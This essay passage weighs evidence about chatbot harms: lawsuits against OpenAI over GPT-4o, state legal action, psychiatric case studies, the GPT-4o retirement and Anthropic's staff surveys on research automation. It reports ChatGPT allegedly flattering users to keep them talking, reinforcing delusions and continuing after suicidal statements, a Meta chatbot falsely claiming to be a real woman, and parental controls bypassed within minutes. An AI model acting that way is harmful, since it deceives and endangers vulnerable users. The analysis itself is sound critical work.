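OpenAI responded to the Raine family's lawsuit on 26 August 2025, the day they filed it. It wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis weighed heavily on it, and that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A month later it introduced parental controls. Raine (2025) told the Senate in *Questions for the Record* that a Washington Post columnist then got round them within minutes. The columnist's account is also a first-person report, but other people could check it by repeating what he did.

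In October 2025, OpenAI said changes to ChatGPT's model had cut undesirable answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. It did not show how many users were better off as a result. The same month, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, citing news reports and questions from regulators. Both companies were facing lawsuits and bad publicity, so the changes don't show that they accepted the families' explanation of what had happened.

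### Lawsuits

On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. They allege that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o and designed it to keep people talking by flattering them and imitating empathy (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025). Four of the cases concern people who died by suicide, so only Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin could describe their own experience. Fortune (2025) reports a claim in the lawsuits that ChatGPT harmed even people with no earlier mental health problems.

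In February 2026, a San Francisco court agreed to handle 12 lawsuits against OpenAI together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The increase is poor evidence that harm is becoming more common, because publicity about the first cases helps other families find lawyers.

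A plaintiff has to show that a defect or a careless decision contributed substantially to one injury, not that ChatGPT harms people on average. The court can also make OpenAI hand over logs and internal documents that the public can't get. Some of the main disputes are about legal questions other than causation. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect it from the strict rules on defective products. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a case over a man who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI had wanted it dismissed because a similar case was in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had fed the man's delusions or caused the deaths.

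Settlements also do not establish cause. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts five settled wrongful-death cases involving AI companions. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing.

Lawyers need to choose carefully what they count in chat transcripts, as one of the newest cases shows. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026 after discussing Stoic philosophy with ChatGPT. Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). These are basic terms in ancient ethics, so a harmless conversation about Stoicism could contain them just as often. The lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT carried on after Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts and romanticised death. That would be much more serious, and the transcript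 could confirm it.

### State governments

In August 2025, state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children and chatbots. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025) published the letter, which refers to a Reuters investigation of Meta's chatbot policies. Written policies are good evidence of what a company allows, and they don't depend on anyone remembering or interpreting an experience.

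A second letter, in December, relied more on individual cases. In it, 42 attorneys general asked 13 AI companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) says they wanted safety tests, clear warnings and procedures for recalling a product. It lists five incidents, including Adam Raine's death, the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida and the death of a 76-year-old man in New Jersey. A crisis hotline message might have helped the teenagers, but it would not have helped the man in New Jersey, who fell while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman.

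On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, with long passages that were identical across the complaints. Florida had sued in June. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The most useful evidence for that claim is what the company promised and what it knew. The states cite whistleblowers, OpenAI's own admissions, and reports of people whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged in suicide, violence or delusions. They also allege harm to critical thinking, though public worry about this far exceeds the experimental evidence for it.

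Legislatures have mostly chosen modest rules. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds break reminders for children. Megan Garcia, the mother of the boy in Florida, campaigned for it. Mills notes that SB 243 also lets people sue without waiting for a regulator, and that Connecticut has passed its own law, SB 5. From July 2027, Californian operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will have gaps too, but they won't depend on people volunteering accounts of their experiences.

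### What doctors found later

Medical evidence on these claims began to appear in 2026. The study of 215,712 patients' records that found 28 cases of "AI psychosis" also classified the chatbot's role. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the study, reports that in 18 cases the chatbot amplified distorted ideas the patient already had, and in three it acted as a trigger in someone without symptoms. This supports the families' claim that chatbots can feed delusions, but gives much less support to the stronger claim that they make healthy people psychotic. Lee notes that the study doesn't prove causation and probably missed cases.

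About 61 per cent of the 28 patients were having their first episode of psychosis. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports a suggestion that such patients may be especially vulnerable. That may be right, but doctors probably ask more about recent habits during a first episode, which would also make them more likely to hear about chatbot use.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes one of the more persuasive individual cases. A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became severely manic and came to believe that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and no history of drug use. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was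 well and working full time. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It lacks some of the rival explanations in Ms. A's case, such as stimulant use. But mania often begins in a person's twenties and can make people write a great deal, so his intense use of ChatGPT could have been partly an early symptom.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Raine asked the Senate to have GPT-4o withdrawn if OpenAI could not guarantee that ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o five weeks earlier for other reasons, and thousands of users had demanded it back.

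On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested on Reddit and X that they had lost a friend, a writing partner or a source of comfort. One told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and Altman wrote that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake.

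These reports rely less on memory than most accounts of long-term AI use, because people had just used both models and were describing a loss they had felt that week. They are good evidence that many users valued GPT-4o and that losing it hurt, but they don't show that it had been good for them. Someone GPT-4o had helped through a bereavement might have written the same message as someone who had stopped seeing her friends because of the model. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how their lives had changed while they used it and how they were a few months after losing it.

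OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. This time it gave two weeks' notice and said it had used the feedback to give newer models more warmth and more adjustable personalities. It also said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Most users had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o, so the share was higher among those who could. Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people. The families suing over GPT-4o are far fewer, but some of them had lost a child. Counting reports on each side can't settle which group should have prevailed.

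### Asking the staff

Anthropic has used first-person reports to judge whether its models could do AI research. The worry is that AI that speeds up its own development could become dangerous faster than people can respond. Under the policy that applied to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic reports the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. METR notes that the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people, while the card for a Claude Mythos model reported a poll of 130 people on Slack.

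The surveys matter more as models improve. According to the Opus 4.6 card, the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. That result is not decisive, because if a sixth of all staff had thought it could, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about 5 per cent of the time.

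One extreme answer can also distort an average from so few people. Suppose 15 employees say that AI makes them 1.5 times as productive and one says ten times. The mean is 2.0, but it would be 1.5 without that person. Among 130 people, the same answer would raise the mean by less than 0.1. A larger poll won't help, though, if most of the staff make the same mistake, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

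If employees overestimate how much AI helps them, Anthropic may add safeguards too early, which is safer than adding them too late. But researchers asked whether a model could replace a colleague could underestimate it. They may be slow to believe that a machine can do work like their own, and they have an interest in the company being able to release its model. Still, they have used the model for real research, unlike outsiders reading its test scores.

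In May 2026, METR drew on its own survey of technical workers to recommend that companies ask how much AI raises the value of people's work as well as their speed. It also recommended that they question enough people, preferably managers or productivity researchers who can compare many employees.

In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary for a month to keep AI tools, and a few named more than their whole estimated salary. METR also suggests actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that people have a reason to answer carefully.

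### How much evidence is enough?

Kosmyna released the MIT essay-writing study in June 2025 without waiting for peer review, which can take eight months or more. She feared that some policymaker would decide in the meantime, "let's do GPT kindergarten" (Chow, 2025, *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills*). She said developing brains were at the highest risk, but her participants were aged 18 to 39, so the study had no direct evidence about small children. The early release made the term "cognitive debt" famous before other researchers had published their criticisms.

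Those who favour acting early argue that a death is permanent, whereas a company can reverse a design change if it proves unnecessary. A simple rule captures this:

act if *p* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the harm is real, *H* is how much harm acting would prevent if it is real, and *C* is the cost of acting. Suppose flattery by a popular chatbot, if it harms anyone, causes 1,000 severe breakdowns a year, and each costs $200,000 in treatment, lost work and suffering. The total is $200 million a year. The table compares three invented measures, two of which would prevent half the breakdowns.

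| Measure | Cost per year | Harm prevented if real | Worth doing if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the chatbot to flatter less | $5 million | $100 million | 5% |
| Interrupt chats that look delusional | $20 million | $100 million | 20% |
| Withdraw it from 10 million users who value it at $10 a month | $1,200 million | $200 million | never |

Someone who puts *p* at 10 per cent should support the training but not the interruptions. If she then sees logs that are three times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't, her estimate should rise to 25 per cent, which makes the interruptions worthwhile. If she instead reads a story that a journalist would have found whether or not the harm was real, she should stay at 10 per cent. On these figures, no amount of evidence would justify withdrawing the chatbot. But that conclusion depends on the $10, and users' willingness to pay for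 a flattering chatbot may be a poor measure of what it does for them.

The opposing side warns of moral panic, in which alarming stories make a society overreact to a threat. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, describes how panics recur with new technologies. One of her examples is a paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben argues that researchers start from scratch with each new technology, and so produce useful evidence too late for policymakers. She does not claim that worries about new technologies are always groundless.

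Laws written in response to the worst cases can also harm people in very different situations. Suppose a law made chatbots end any conversation that showed signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate implies that this would have cut off about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week (0.15 per cent of 800 million). Some of them would have been in danger from the chatbot. Others may have had no one else to talk to at that hour, and nobody knows how many were in each group. The New York and Californian laws avoid this problem because they require a crisis referral, which doesn't have to end the conversation.

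The case is therefore strongest for measures with a low *C* that target behaviour recorded in the logs, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. Nobody benefits much from that behaviour, so *C* is low, and stopping it doesn't require knowing how often it leads to a death. Italy's €5 million fine against the companion app Replika required even less evidence about users' minds because, Mills reports, the regulator cited inadequate age checks, which it can inspect.

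### Whether doubt is unjust

Some people object to weighing sufferers' accounts in this way. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that listeners commit "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads them to give a speaker's word less credibility than it deserves. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves a black defendant despite the evidence in his favour.

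People who have had delusions are at risk of having their reports dismissed. An engineer might disbelieve everything Brooks says because Brooks once believed in an imaginary mathematical discovery, yet the transcript showed that he was right about ChatGPT's behaviour. Dismissing such reports can also be dangerous, since the users a chatbot affects most may be the only ones who see its worst behaviour.

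But Fricker objects only to doubt that comes from prejudice. A listener can accept that Brooks asked ChatGPT for reassurance and felt betrayed by its answers, and still ask whether ChatGPT caused his delusion. The question would be unfair if only people with a psychiatric history had to answer it. VandeHei, a chief executive, credits AI with the most productive year of his life on no better evidence about cause, but people are much less likely to ask a chief executive for that evidence.

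Fricker describes a second kind of injustice, in which people can't make sense of their own experience because their society has no concept for it. She gives the example of women who suffered sexual harassment before the term existed. The term "AI psychosis" may have given some users a concept they lacked, although it also implies that AI caused their experience.
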